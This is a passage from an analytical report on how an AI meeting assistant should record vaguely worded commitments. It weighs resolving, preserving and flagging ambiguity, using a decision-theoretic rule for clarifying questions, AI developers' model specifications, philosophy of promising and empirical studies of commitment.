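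Suppose a team agrees to "put reliability first this quarter". The engineers expect fewer releases and the support staff expect quicker replies to customers, and both can start work on Monday. An assistant that records "Decision: fewer releases" has settled the matter in the engineers' favour. But the vague version can also cause problems. The research institute in the previous section had trouble with its sponsors because neither side had noticed what the other expected.

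Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this a case of ambiguity collapse, in which a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and so bypasses the ways people normally negotiate and contest meaning. In 2023, an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which of its library books depicted "sex acts". A yes or no answer hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case. People and institutions also settle meanings all the time, but the paper argues that models differ because they are cheap enough to run that the same habits of interpretation can be applied everywhere, because users tend to treat their output as the final answer, and because nobody can appeal against it.

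The paper sorts the risks into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the chance to think a question through, to practise doing so, and to influence what a contested term means. At the level of output, readers no longer see the other interpretations or the borderline cases, and may take the model's value judgement for a neutral fact. At the level of the ecosystem, the effects of many such choices add up. An early interpretation can become the default, different models can converge on the same one, groups can use the same word differently without realising it, and people can lose their tolerance for uncertainty. The paper offers a conceptual argument with examples and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

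Most of its examples are contested public concepts such as "hate speech" or a "qualified" candidate. Some of the argument applies even better to an agreement between particular people. Nobody has special authority over what "democracy" means, but Ben and Ana have more right than any software to say what he offered and what she accepted. If the entry looks settled, they may also skip the short conversation in which they would have worked out who was writing the plan. Early interpretations are quickly treated as fact in an office, and next week's agenda may already list the plan as overdue.

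Other parts of the argument apply poorly to work agreements. A long public argument about the meaning of justice may be valuable in itself, but few people want to keep debating who is writing a migration plan. The ambiguity in Ben's offer is useful for a few days at most, because the client call is already scheduled. The worry that people will lose practice at interpretation matters more for students than for teams keeping task lists. Convergence among models seems a minor concern for any one team, although if every assistant treated "I can take a look" as a promise, people might become wary of saying it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also exclude terms that have one clearly correct sense in context, so their argument gives no reason to leave the entry open if everyone in the room knew that Ben had taken the job.

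### When vagueness protects the wrong person

The main objection to preserving ambiguous wording is that it often helps people avoid doing what they led someone else to expect. Suppose a manager asks an employee to take on a second project and says, "We'll look after you at review time." She turns down other work. At the review, the manager says he only meant that he would mention the project. If the notes kept his vague wording, he can interpret it as he likes, and he has the power to impose that interpretation.

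Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) found that participants associated indirect speech with less accountability for unethical behaviour and with seeing that behaviour as more permissible. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result that denials leave blame unchanged. Being vague at the start may reduce a speaker's accountability, even if denying the meaning afterwards doesn't reduce it further.

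Suchman's question about whom a record serves can therefore count against preserving ambiguity. She worried about managers using firm records to control workers, but here the employee needs a firm record and the manager benefits from a loose one.

Supporters of preserving can reply that resolving the ambiguity wouldn't reliably help her. The assistant might choose the manager's interpretation and write "Manager will mention the project at the review", and his original words would be lost. With the exact words, she can argue that any reasonable person would have heard a promise, which is how the grain buyer won his case over the thumbs-up. This works only if the record also shows how she responded. If she said, "Then I'll turn down the other project", and the manager didn't object, the notes should include that exchange, because keeping his remark without hers would favor him.

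The reply has some force, but it depends on somebody fair reading the record later. An employee who can't safely challenge her manager gains little from an accurate quotation.

### What a preserving record looks like

A preserving record can pair each remark with a short status label. Suppose that Chloe had also promised to send an invoice. The notes might then look like this:

| Topic | What people said | Status |
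|---|---|---|
| Migration plan | Ana said the team needs it before the client call. Ben answered, "Yeah, I can probably take a look." | Nobody has mentioned it since the meeting |
| Date for the plan | Chloe said, "Friday would be good." Ana said, "Great." | Ben did not speak after this |
| Invoice | Chloe said, "I'll send the invoice tonight." | Chloe sent it at 18:10 |

These labels describe events that anyone can check against the transcript or the outbox. A label such as "tentative" or "unconfirmed" would add the assistant's own judgement about where things stand. Verbs need the same care, since "Ben agreed" and "Ben offered" are interpretations, unlike "Ben said". Headings do too, because a reader who finds Ben's quotation under "Action items" will take it as a task however it is worded. A team could also choose its own labels, as the hotrodders did. If everyone on the team knows what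 "Ben's having a look" means, that may be the best entry available.

Preserving still involves interpretation, because the assistant has to decide which remarks to keep. If it leaves out Ana's statement of need, Ben's answer looks like idle interest.

Exact quotation also raises Suchman's worry about accountability. A manager who wants to blame Ben can use Ben's exact words against him more easily than a loose summary, and people who know that an assistant records every phrase may hedge more or talk elsewhere. A paraphrase that keeps the same level of commitment, such as "Ben said he could probably look at the plan", partly avoids these problems. The team could put the paraphrase in the shared notes and limit access to the transcript to people who attended the meeting.

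## The case for flagging: mark the doubt and ask when it matters

Ben can say in one line whether he is writing the migration plan. If the assistant resolves his remark, it is guessing at the answer, and if it preserves the remark, Ana has to guess. Supporters of flagging would have the assistant mark the item as unsettled and ask the people affected by the answer. They don't want it to ask about every loose phrase, so much of their case is about when a question is worth asking.

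### How listeners complete a contribution

This view starts from Clark and Schaefer's contribution model of grounding. In this model, a speaker's contribution to a conversation is complete only once the listener has accepted it by giving enough evidence of understanding. Putting the remark into their own words gives much stronger evidence than simply continuing to pay attention, because the speaker can then hear any mistake and correct it.

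Clarifying questions are a normal part of this process. If Ana had answered Ben with "Look at it, or write it?", Clark and Schaefer would have counted her question and his reply as steps towards accepting his first remark. But she said "Great" after Chloe had spoken, and nobody rephrased Ben's offer. An assistant can supply the missing step by asking Ben what he is taking on.

Acceptance here means understanding, not consent. Ana could understand Ben perfectly and still turn down his offer, and Ben might owe her something even though nobody restated it. So the model can't show that a commitment binds people only after they confirm it, but it does support treating the assistant's entry in the notes as a new utterance addressed to Ben and Ana. Until they respond, the assistant has no evidence that they read the entry the same way or agree with it.

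An assistant rarely needs to ask about a clear remark. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barney tells Betty, "I'll feed the cat", and his commitment to feeding it becomes part of their common ground, the information they presume they share. Chloe's "I'll send the invoice tonight" works the same way, and asking her to confirm it would waste her time.

### When a question is worth its cost

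Deciding whether to ask is a choice under uncertainty, a framing that *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) credits to Paek and Horvitz (2000). Under this approach, a system keeps a probability for each thing the user might mean, then acts or asks depending on which has the better average outcome.

The same reasoning gives a rule for recorded commitments. Suppose the assistant has drafted but not filed the entry "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday". Let p be the chance that Ben would confirm the entry as written, F the harm from a false commitment, M the harm from a missed one, and c the burden of asking.

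- Recording the item costs (1 − p)F on average, because the entry is false whenever Ben would not have confirmed it.
- Omitting the item costs pM on average, because the notes lack a real commitment whenever he would have.
- Asking costs c, whatever he replies.

Asking has a lower expected loss than omitting when p is above c/M, and than recording when p is below 1 − c/F. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between those two values.

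For Ben, suppose F = 10, M = 4 and c = 1. A false entry is worse than a missing one here because Ana might promise the client a document that nobody is writing, whereas someone would probably notice a missing item before the call. With these numbers, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9.

| Chance that Ben would confirm | Cost of recording | Cost of omitting | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
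|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | Omit |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Record |

If the assistant can't ask, it should record the item only when p is above F/(F + M), which is about 0.71 here. The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" is right only if the two errors are equally bad. An assistant that applied it to Ben at p = 0.6 would record the item, for an average loss of 4, compared with 2.4 for leaving it out.

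A question is most useful at that same value of 0.71, where recording and omitting each have an expected loss of about 2.9. If the loss from asking is greater than that, the assistant should never ask. This may often be true of a support centre, which has to ring the customer back to ask. Small tasks don't justify questions either. If both errors carry a loss of 2 and a question carries a loss of 1, asking never does better than the best alternative. With a large refund, a false commitment might carry a loss of 100, and then the assistant should ask even when it is 98 per cent sure.

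Khebour and Krishnaswamy apply similar reasoning to shopping conversations, in which a customer refers to an item and the assistant must identify it. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. If two jackets fit the description equally well, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that tells them apart and then answering correctly scores 0.9. In 1,701 of their 2,483 test cases, the right choice was to ask no questions.

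They also stress that a question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the assistant reports. If Ana said later in the meeting that she would write the plan herself, the assistant gains nothing by asking Ben what he meant.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that the answer settles the matter. Khebour and Krishnaswamy could assume this because their customer is a script that always replies truthfully, but Ben may not reply at all. Suppose he gives a clear answer with probability r, and the assistant otherwise records or omits the item, whichever has the lower expected loss. At p = 0.6, asking has an expected loss of 1 + (1 − r) × 2.4, which is less than the 2.4 for omitting as long as r is above about 0.42. So asking can make sense even if Ben ignores half of the assistant's questions, but not if he ignores six in ten.

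Even a clear answer gives only one person's understanding of the agreement. If Ben says he meant to review a draft, Ana may reply that she heard him offer to write it. This hardly matters for planning, because Ana now knows she needs someone else to write it. It matters more when people rely on a remark before anyone asks about it. The manager in the earlier example said, "We'll look after you at review time." An assistant could ask him what he meant, so the employee wouldn't have to challenge him. But if he answers after she has turned down other work, he can choose the weaker meaning. The notes should therefore keep his original words and her response next to whatever he says later.

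The rule also treats the entry as a single claim, but the line about Ben makes several. Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that he agreed to do something about the plan, a 0.7 chance that he meant to write it if he did agree, and a 0.6 chance that he would accept Friday if he is writing it. The chance that he would confirm the whole line is then about 0.4. A sensible assistant would record that Ben is helping with the plan and ask only what he will produce and when.

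The rule doesn't require estimates as precise as these figures, which an assistant probably couldn't produce. Whether language models can estimate such chances at all is a separate question. With the figures above, an assistant that puts p at 0.6 when the true value is 0.4 or 0.8 still makes the right choice. It goes wrong when it is 95 per cent sure of something whose true chance is about 50 per cent, because then it doesn't ask.

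It is harder to agree on how bad each outcome would be than on how likely it is. Ben has to answer the assistant's question and bears much of the harm from a false entry, while Ana bears most of the harm from a missed one. If Ana sets up the assistant, she may choose numbers that favour recording. A team could instead agree on a few plain rules, such as always checking before recording a deadline for someone who didn't state it themselves.

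### Giving several readings at once

An assistant can also set out the possible meanings and let the reader pick. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a language model to reply to an ambiguous request with a list of interpretations, each followed by its own answer. In one example, a user asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, so the reply gives a labelled database query for each meaning. If a request has only one sensible meaning, the reply should contain only one answer.

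Saparina and Lapata compare this with two alternatives. A clarifying question takes at least one more round of conversation. A long answer that covers every reading avoids this, but it doesn't label the readings, so people may find it overwhelming and other software can't easily use it. It also fails when the readings contradict each other. Saparina and Lapata allow up to five readings, which covers most cases in existing collections of ambiguous questions, and suggest that a clarifying question may work better when there are more. In two of the collections they used, ambiguous questions averaged between two and three answers.

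For the Ben example, such a list might look like this:

> The agreement about the migration plan has three possible readings. If Ben is writing the plan, Ana can expect a document from him. If he is reviewing a draft, the plan still needs an author. If he is checking whether he has time, Ana should hear from him before she relies on him.

The list is more useful than a warning that the item is unclear because it includes the consequence of each reading. Ana can see that two of the three readings leave her without an author.

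A list of interpretations works best when the reader already knows which one is right. Someone who asked for films knows what they meant, so picking the query they want is quicker than answering a question. Ana doesn't know what Ben meant. If she reads the list first, she may pick the version that suits her, and the assistant will have helped her resolve the ambiguity in her own favour. Sending the list to Ben first avoids this, but that amounts to asking him a multiple-choice question.

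Listing the possible readings also helps when nobody is available to clarify. After a support call, an assistant could note that the agent either promised a refund or only promised to ask about one, so the next employee knows to check before telling the customer anything. A list also suits work where trying every reading takes little effort. An assistant can run two database queries and show both results, but it can't act on both readings when the question is whether Ben agreed to write the plan.

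Long lists of possible readings are unhelpful. If the owner, the product and the date can each be read two ways, there are eight combinations. Even after the assistant removes the ones that make no sense, a reader would probably prefer two short questions. A task list full of alternatives also lacks the clarity that people keep task lists for.

### What the developers' own rules say

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included the instruction "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", but only as a guideline. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) defined guidelines as instructions that context alone can override. It also told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and gave the example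 of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

Agents have more freedom to make assumptions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details on its own while controlling real-world side effects. The considerations include favouring reversible steps and avoiding bad surprises. Under that guidance, an assistant might add the plan to a draft task list that Ben can edit, but it should not email the client to promise a document on Friday.

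OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among five underlying values. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible readings if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives as needed. The new text also warns against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Its example is someone who might come to regret sending an angry email, but the warning also fits Ben, who may not have agreed to write the plan even if he is very likely to end up writing it.

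The Model Spec's new section on memory and context applies more directly to notes. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German trade site, reports that models should distinguish what a user said from what they inferred. They should not save a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. One example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. The decision rule also favors checking here, because paying a fraudster does far more harm than sending one message.

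Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. The changed bank details may be one of the obvious ones, since almost anyone would check. Ben's remark is harder, because neither error would be a disaster and asking has its own downside.

These principles also mostly concern one user and what that user wants. In a meeting, Ana may be the user, and Ben only someone the assistant writes about. If Ana wants to see the firm entry, faithfulness to her intent might even favour it. To protect Ben, an assistant would have to separate what he said from what it inferred, as it would for Ana. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

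Anthropic relies less on specific rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company wants models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following rules mechanically, though it keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. Under that approach, the assistant would judge in each case whether to ask Ben. This should cope better with unusual meetings than a fixed threshold would, but Ben can't easily tell in advance when the assistant will check with him. Anthropic notes that specific rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

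### Questions that interrupt people

Every question takes someone away from other work. A one-hour meeting might easily contain a dozen loosely worded offers, and an assistant that asked about each one as it came up would ruin the meeting. People who get too many questions may also stop reading them, and then their answers no longer settle anything.

Grouping questions into one message saves Ben effort. Suppose that interrupting his work to open a message takes 0.8 units of effort and answering each question takes 0.2. Five separate messages then take 5 units in total, while one message with five questions takes 1.8. Once the assistant already has a reason to write to him, another question adds only 0.2, so by the rule it should ask about items that it would otherwise have recorded or left out. But it shouldn't ask too many questions at once. Given a form with fifteen items, Ben may tick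 "yes" for all of them without thinking, and those answers would be no more reliable than the assistant's guesses.

Grouping questions can also delay an urgent one. If Ana writes to the client straight after the meeting, a question that reaches Ben at five o'clock comes too late. The assistant could ask about the plan immediately, because someone else is about to rely on it, and hold the less urgent questions until the end of the day.

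### Questions that extract a promise

Asking about an ambiguous agreement can also change it. If Ben said "probably" to avoid turning down Ana, his manager, then asking him in front of her whether he is writing the plan forces him to refuse openly or make a promise he had avoided. The flagged entry at the start of this report has this problem, because it questions Ben in notes that the whole team can read.

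The rule can account for this pressure. Let p now be the chance that Ben would confirm the entry if he felt free to answer, and let s be the chance that he says yes under pressure when he would otherwise have said no. If a promise made under pressure does as much harm as a false entry, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − p)sF. At p = 0.6 and s = 0.5 this comes to 3, which is worse than leaving the item out. With these numbers, an assistant that can only ask in front of Ana should ask only if s is below 0.35. Nobody can determine s from a transcript, but it is surely higher when the other person decides Ben's pay.

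Asking Ben privately should lower it. The wording matters too, since a yes-or-no question about a task he has half accepted invites a yes. The Coordinator's menus, for all their faults, gave users a way to decline or to say when they would know. An assistant can offer Ben the same range:

> What should the notes say about the migration plan?
> - Ben will write it by ____
> - Ben will comment on a draft
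> - Not agreed
> - Ben will say by Wednesday

Choosing "Not agreed" has to be as easy and safe as choosing any other answer. If Ben chooses it and the assistant writes "Ben declined the migration plan", he will learn to avoid it. If the assistant writes "The migration plan has no owner yet", Ana learns what she needs to know and Ben isn't presented as unwilling. For the same reason, the assistant should treat silence as no answer and leave the item open.

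Ana and Ben still each need to know that the other knows the outcome. If the assistant asks Ben privately and then tells Ana privately, neither can be sure what the other has been told. The assistant should therefore put the result in the shared notes once Ben has approved the wording.

Sometimes the assistant can avoid putting Ben on the spot by asking Ana instead. She can say whether she needs someone to write the plan or only check it. A clearer request gives Ben a proper chance to accept, refuse or offer something else.

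Even so, Ben can't stay vague for as long as he likes. The option to answer by Wednesday gives him a few days, and after that Ana's need to prepare for the client call seems to matter more than his wish to keep her guessing. Other vague agreements have no such date. The engineers and support staff who agreed to "put reliability first" may work together for months with different understandings of it. Asking them which reading is correct may start a dispute that neither side wanted, so an assistant should include that risk in c, along with the minute it takes them to reply.

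## Is there a fact about what was agreed?

The note "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday" can be accurate only if there is a fact about what Ben agreed to in the meeting. People who want the assistant to resolve the ambiguity assume that there is one and that a good listener can usually find it. If there isn't, the assistant has no right answer to guess, and an accurate note can contain little more than Ben's own words. Flagging the ambiguity is useful if Ben knows something that nobody could learn from the transcript, or if he and Ana can still settle the matter.

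Philosophers disagree about what a commitment consists of. Some define it by the speaker's intention, others by the public exchange, a goal the group shares, or what the hearer has come to count on. The choice of theory hardly matters for Chloe's "I'll send the invoice tonight", but it can change the answer for Ben.

### What Ben meant

Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, defends the view that speech acts are explained by the speaker's intentions. On this view, a speaker says something to produce a state of mind in the hearer, partly by letting the hearer recognise that aim. Someone who asserts that Oslo is north of Copenhagen is trying to produce a belief, while someone who asks a friend to fly to Stockholm is trying to produce an intention. A person who promises makes their own intention public so that the hearer can take it into account.

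Harris explains the resulting obligation with the example of two people baking a cake together. They intend their plans to fit together, so if one handles the wet ingredients, the other should handle the dry ones. If one promises to add the vanilla extract and doesn't, the other has planned on a false expectation and can fairly complain. Ana, Ben and Chloe are preparing for a client call in much the same way, so Ben owes Ana whatever he meant her to expect, whether that was a finished plan or comments on a draft.

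Under this theory, Ben is normally the best witness to what he took on, and his wording is only evidence of it. Harris imagines someone who tells an addiction counsellor that they will go back to using drugs, and asks for help preventing it. The speaker is making a prediction. People also describe their own future actions when they promise, so a hearer can mistake this kind of prediction for a promise. If Ben was only predicting that he would have a free hour, a note that he took the job is false, even if everyone else in the room would have written the same thing.

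The theory gives no answer if Ben hadn't made up his mind. People often begin to reply before they have decided how much they are offering, which was one of Suchman's reasons for distrusting menus of speech acts. In that case, there is no fact for Ben to supply later, although he may honestly believe he remembers one.

A related theory depends less on Ben's actual state of mind. Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that a person who promises expresses a resolve to act, and that expressing it in public brings the commitments of that resolve whether or not the person has it, so even an insincere promise binds. Ben would probably owe very little on this account, since someone who says he "can probably" do something doesn't usually present himself as resolved to do it, unless his team says "probably" just to be polite.

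### What Ben did in public

Geurts holds that people can commit themselves without meaning to, and treats a commitment as a relation between two people and a possible state of affairs. In the notation as Harris sets it out, C<sub>a,b</sub> p means that person a is committed to person b to act consistently with p being true. Person b may then act on p, and may hold person a responsible for the consequences if p turns out false. If Ben promised Ana the migration plan, then a is Ben, b is Ana, and p is "Ben writes the migration plan".

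Geurts distinguishes promises, in which the proposition p is a goal of the speaker, from statements, in which the speaker need only act as though p were true. Even a statement creates duties. Someone who says it snowed in April should be able to give a reason for thinking so, avoid implying the opposite, and say so openly if they change their mind.

If Ben only predicted that he would probably have time, he doesn't owe Ana a plan. But he does have a duty to tell her if he can see by Wednesday that he will have no time. An assistant would overstate that duty by noting that he will deliver the plan, and would miss it by leaving him out of the notes.

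Geurts's theory also implies that there is a fact about what was agreed, and Ben has no special authority over it. Anyone who heard the exchange and knows how the team talks could judge it as well as he can. This helps an assistant that resolves ambiguity, because it has the words of the exchange and may have the team's history too. The courts' objective test relies on much the same idea.

Harris objects that commitments of this kind can exist without anyone knowing about them. Suppose that by any ordinary standard Ben offered a review, but he and Ana both left the room convinced he had offered to write the plan. Harris argues that on Geurts's account Ben could still be committed to the review, even though neither of them knows it and it won't affect what they do. He concludes that people have more reason to care what others believe about their commitments than about the commitments themselves.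 This seems right for a task list. If Ben and Ana agree about what he is doing, an assistant that used the transcript to correct them would only get in the way.

In *Think twice before paving illocutionary paradise*, Green (2019) also defends intention-based theories, arguing that Geurts attacks a straw version of them that relies on too narrow an idea of intentional action. The two sides will usually agree about a speaker whose words match what they mean, but disagree about someone like Ben, whose words may have been weaker or stronger than his intention.

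Geurts also thinks that a speech act succeeds only if the hearer accepts it. In 1996 the computational linguist Marilyn Walker published an account of how people in a conversation infer that a partner has accepted or rejected what they said. A reply that contradicts a proposal rejects it. But people can also reject a proposal with a reply that is consistent with it, so consistency alone doesn't show acceptance. For example, they can say something weaker and let the other person infer that the stronger claim doesn't hold.

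Ben's "take a look" may be a rejection of this kind. If Ana was proposing that he write the plan, he didn't contradict her, but he mentioned only a much smaller job. His silence about Friday could mean that he accepted the date, or just as easily that he hoped nobody would bring it up again. An assistant that treats anything short of an explicit refusal as a yes will therefore record commitments that people politely turned down.

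### What Ana was counting on

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from what people do together. She holds that people who share a goal have implicitly agreed to pursue it as a single body. *Cueing implicit commitment*, by Bonalumi, Isella and Michael, adapts one of her examples, in which two colleagues, Polly and Pam, chat on the office balcony every afternoon. They never agreed to this, but over time each may come to feel much as if they had, and Pam may hesitate before skipping a day.

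Ana's "we need the migration plan" fits this account. If the three of them were already preparing for the client call together, Ben may have had some duty to help before he spoke, and his "probably" wouldn't cancel it. But a joint commitment to have the plan ready doesn't assign the writing to anyone in particular. The entry "The team needs to produce a migration plan before the client call" could be true even if every entry that assigns the plan to a named person is false.

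Another group of theories makes the hearer's reliance central. T. M. Scanlon argues that people ought to keep their promises because promising leads others to expect things of them. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021) find a similar idea in work by Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz, that someone who intentionally leads another person to rely on them is committed to living up to that reliance. If so, a promise is only one way of creating a commitment. Bonalumi and her co-authors propose two conditions for a commitment, that one person has led another to rely on them for something and that both of them know it. Relying means changing one's plans because one expects the other to act. Saying nothing can be enough. If a friend will expect you at her party unless you tell her otherwise, and you both know this, your silence may commit you to going.

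Whether Ben is committed then depends partly on what he and Ana did after he spoke. If she had said, "Then I'll tell the client they'll have it on Monday", and Ben had not objected, he would owe her a plan whatever he had meant by "take a look". If she had rearranged her week without telling him, he would not owe her one. In the meeting she said only "Great", which gave no sign that she was changing her plans.

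The record can change these facts. Suppose Ben reads "Ben will deliver the migration plan by Friday", knows that Ana has read it too, and says nothing while she books the client. The entry was false when the assistant wrote it, but by the end of the week Ben may owe her the plan because he let her count on him. So whether Ben later accepts the job doesn't by itself show whether the assistant understood the meeting correctly.

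### Commitments that nobody stated

Experiments can show what Ben's colleagues are likely to hold against him, though not what he owes. In the first of four studies by Bonalumi and colleagues, 364 people read about two friends, Beth and Ashley, who argue about when to set off for the seaside. Ashley insists that she will come at seven, and Beth insists that she will be waiting at nine. Beth then changes her mind and messages Ashley that she will be ready at seven. In one version the message never arrives, in another Beth can see that Ashley has read it, and in a third Ashley replies that she will be there. In all three, Ashley turns up at nine. Participants thought Ashley had behaved worse if she had read the message than if it had never arrived (p < 0.001). Replying made no significant further difference (p = 0.32).

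Ashley had already said "I will pick you up at 7 a.m.!", and Beth's message could count as accepting that offer, so this isn't quite a commitment without a promise. The second study, with 123 people, used a clearer case. Betty emails her colleague Ann to ask her to bring an old analysis to a workshop. A read receipt shows that Ann opened the email, but Ann arrives without the analysis. Participants judged Ann more harshly than if the email hadn't reached her (p = 0.001). Their judgments weren't significantly milder than if she had told Betty she would bring it (p = 0.82), but with groups of 40 and 31 people, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

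The third study, with 81 people, found no clear differences. Its story depended on a smile during a conversation about an office party, and almost a third of the participants misunderstood what one of the characters knew. The fourth study, with 238 people, used a new story told in photographs, in which eye contact showed that both characters knew about the reliance. Judgements of wrongdoing again followed the original pattern.

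Ann's silence may account for some of the blame. Ignoring a colleague's request after reading it is inconsiderate, even if she owed Betty nothing. The researchers asked participants how wrongly Ann had behaved, how annoyed they would feel and whether they would want to deal with her again, but not whether she had committed herself. Betty had also asked Ann directly for something specific, whereas Chloe's "Friday would be good" was addressed to nobody in particular. The studies give a reason to hold Ben to a date he never mentioned if he could see that Ana was planning around it, but not merely because he heard it.

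### Stated and implied promises

Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, tested whether it matters if a speaker states a promise or only implies it. Each of their three studies compared an explicit promise the hearer relied on, an implied promise the hearer relied on, and an explicit promise whose details the hearer didn't need. The speaker always let the hearer down. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how far they agreed that the speaker owed an apology, that they would rely on the speaker in future, and that the speaker had failed to live up to a promise.

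In the first study, 255 people read one of two stories. In one, a man needs a loan back by Monday to pay his rent, and his friend says "I will definitely pay you back" but pays on Thursday. The other was about watering plants. Adding the missing detail to the speaker's words, such as "before Monday", made no significant difference to any of the ratings, although the effect on whether people thought a promise had been broken came close (p = 0.053). Reliance mattered more. When the rent wasn't due until Friday, participants were less inclined to say that the friend owed an apology or had broken a promise, even if he had said "before Monday" and missed that deadline.

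The second study, with 294 people, included a remark much like Ben's. A student whose thesis is due in three days asks another student, Jen, to check her English. Jen answers, "I have some free time tomorrow", but returns the thesis a day after the deadline. In the explicit version, she adds, "I'll read it then." The other story concerned a guest who brought no food to a shared lunch. The explicit words did not significantly affect whether participants would rely on the speaker again (p = 1.000) or thought an apology was due, but they did make participants more likely to say the speaker had broken a promise (p = 0.046).

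A third study, with 310 people, used a video clip and a comic strip, and the results differed so much that the researchers analysed them separately. In the strip, one of two colleagues offers to fetch umbrellas and comes back with only one. Participants were more inclined to say that this colleague had broken a promise and owed an apology when the wording was "two umbrellas" than when it was "something" (p < 0.001 for both). The wording again had no significant effect on whether they would rely on the colleague in future (p = 0.28). In the clip, about minding a laptop, neither wording nor reliance made a clear difference. The researchers suspect that the owner still needed the promise even with other people at the table.

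When participants decided whether to trust someone again, they seem to have looked mainly at what the other person had been counting on. The exact words seem to have mattered more when they judged whether someone had broken a promise. If Ben doesn't produce the plan, his colleagues may trust him less but still hesitate to say he broke a promise. The entry "Ana is counting on Ben for the plan" might therefore be true when "Ben promised the plan" is not, so an assistant has no reason to treat the first as shorthand for the second.

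Other researchers have argued that speakers are more strongly committed to what they say than to what they imply. Bonalumi and colleagues acknowledge that people have cited experiments by Lee and Pinker, and by Diana Mazzarella and colleagues (2018), in support of this. They also accept that literal wording has a special status in some formal settings. When a lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zürich. He falsely implied that he had never had one himself, but the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction.

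The evidence doesn't show that wording is irrelevant. All the participants in the 2020 studies were North American, the researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that two versions are equivalent. Explicit wording probably counts for more when people treat the record formally, such as when a manager uses the task list to decide bonuses. In a small team that uses its list as a reminder, what Ana was visibly counting on may matter more.

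### Commitments that come in degrees

The discussion so far has assumed that Ben either owes Ana something or doesn't. Bonalumi and colleagues questioned this by turning the coffee-break example into an experiment. They asked 260 people to imagine that they had met Pam on the fifth-floor balcony every day for three years. One afternoon she doesn't turn up. In one version the participant's office is now on the first floor, so reaching the balcony means climbing five flights of stairs, and in the other the office is just around the corner from the balcony. Agreement that Pam owed an apology, on a scale from 0 to 5, averaged 2.38 after the climb and 1.87 without it (p = 0.003). A second story, with 200 people, produced a larger difference (2.56 versus 1.79).

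Two more studies varied how long the routine had lasted. In one, 196 people's agreement that Pam owed an explanation averaged 3.13 when the coffee breaks had gone on for three years and 2.10 when they had gone on for three days. The other used a different story with 191 people, and the averages were 2.29 and 1.39. Answers in all four studies tended to fall near the middle of the scale, and the researchers conclude that people see unstated commitments as a matter of degree.

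But a middling score has other explanations. Someone might think Pam was fully committed but that a missed coffee break hardly calls for an apology, or might be unsure whether she was committed at all. The studies are better evidence that effort and habit strengthen people's expectations than that a commitment can partly exist.

If commitments do come in degrees, an assistant has to distinguish being unsure whether a commitment was firm from being sure that it was weak. It may be 60 per cent sure that Ben firmly agreed to look at the plan, or it may be quite sure that he agreed loosely, in a way that lets him drop it if something more urgent comes up. The word "probably" in a note could describe either situation. Asking Ben can remove the doubt in the first case. In the second case there is no doubt to remove, and the accurate entry is "Ben will look at the plan if he has time."

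### How far trained readers agree

Disagreement among annotators, people whom researchers train to label texts, is another kind of evidence. If annotators read the same meeting with the same instructions and keep choosing different labels, the right answer must at least be hard to find. They often disagree this way about action items. *Meeting Action Item Detection with Regularized Context Modeling* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on the ICSI corpus, a collection of 75 recorded meetings, in which annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.36. Those annotations covered 18 of the meetings and are no longer publicly available.

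Liu and colleagues labelled their own set of 424 Chinese meetings, mostly about work, in which two to four people talked for 15 to 30 minutes. They wrote detailed guidelines with many examples. To save effort, they selected only sentences that contained both a time expression, such as "tomorrow", and an action verb, such as "finish". Three annotators then independently labelled each sentence with the surrounding conversation in view. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was still only 0.47.

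Their filter would probably have removed Ben's reply, which mentions no time, and Chloe's remark about Friday, which names no action. The 0.47 therefore measures how well annotators agreed about sentences that already looked something like tasks. It doesn't measure how well they would agree about the loosest offers.

People agreed more about decisions. In *Meeting Decision Tracker* (Inoue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), annotators labelled transcripts of Japanese client meetings in banking, insurance and other fields. Two annotators judged each utterance, and their kappa was 0.672. The annotators had prepared a shared list of phrases that often appear in decisions, such as "I decided to" and "I have to". A shared list makes labels more consistent, but they can still be wrong, since someone who says "I have to" may only be complaining about their workload.

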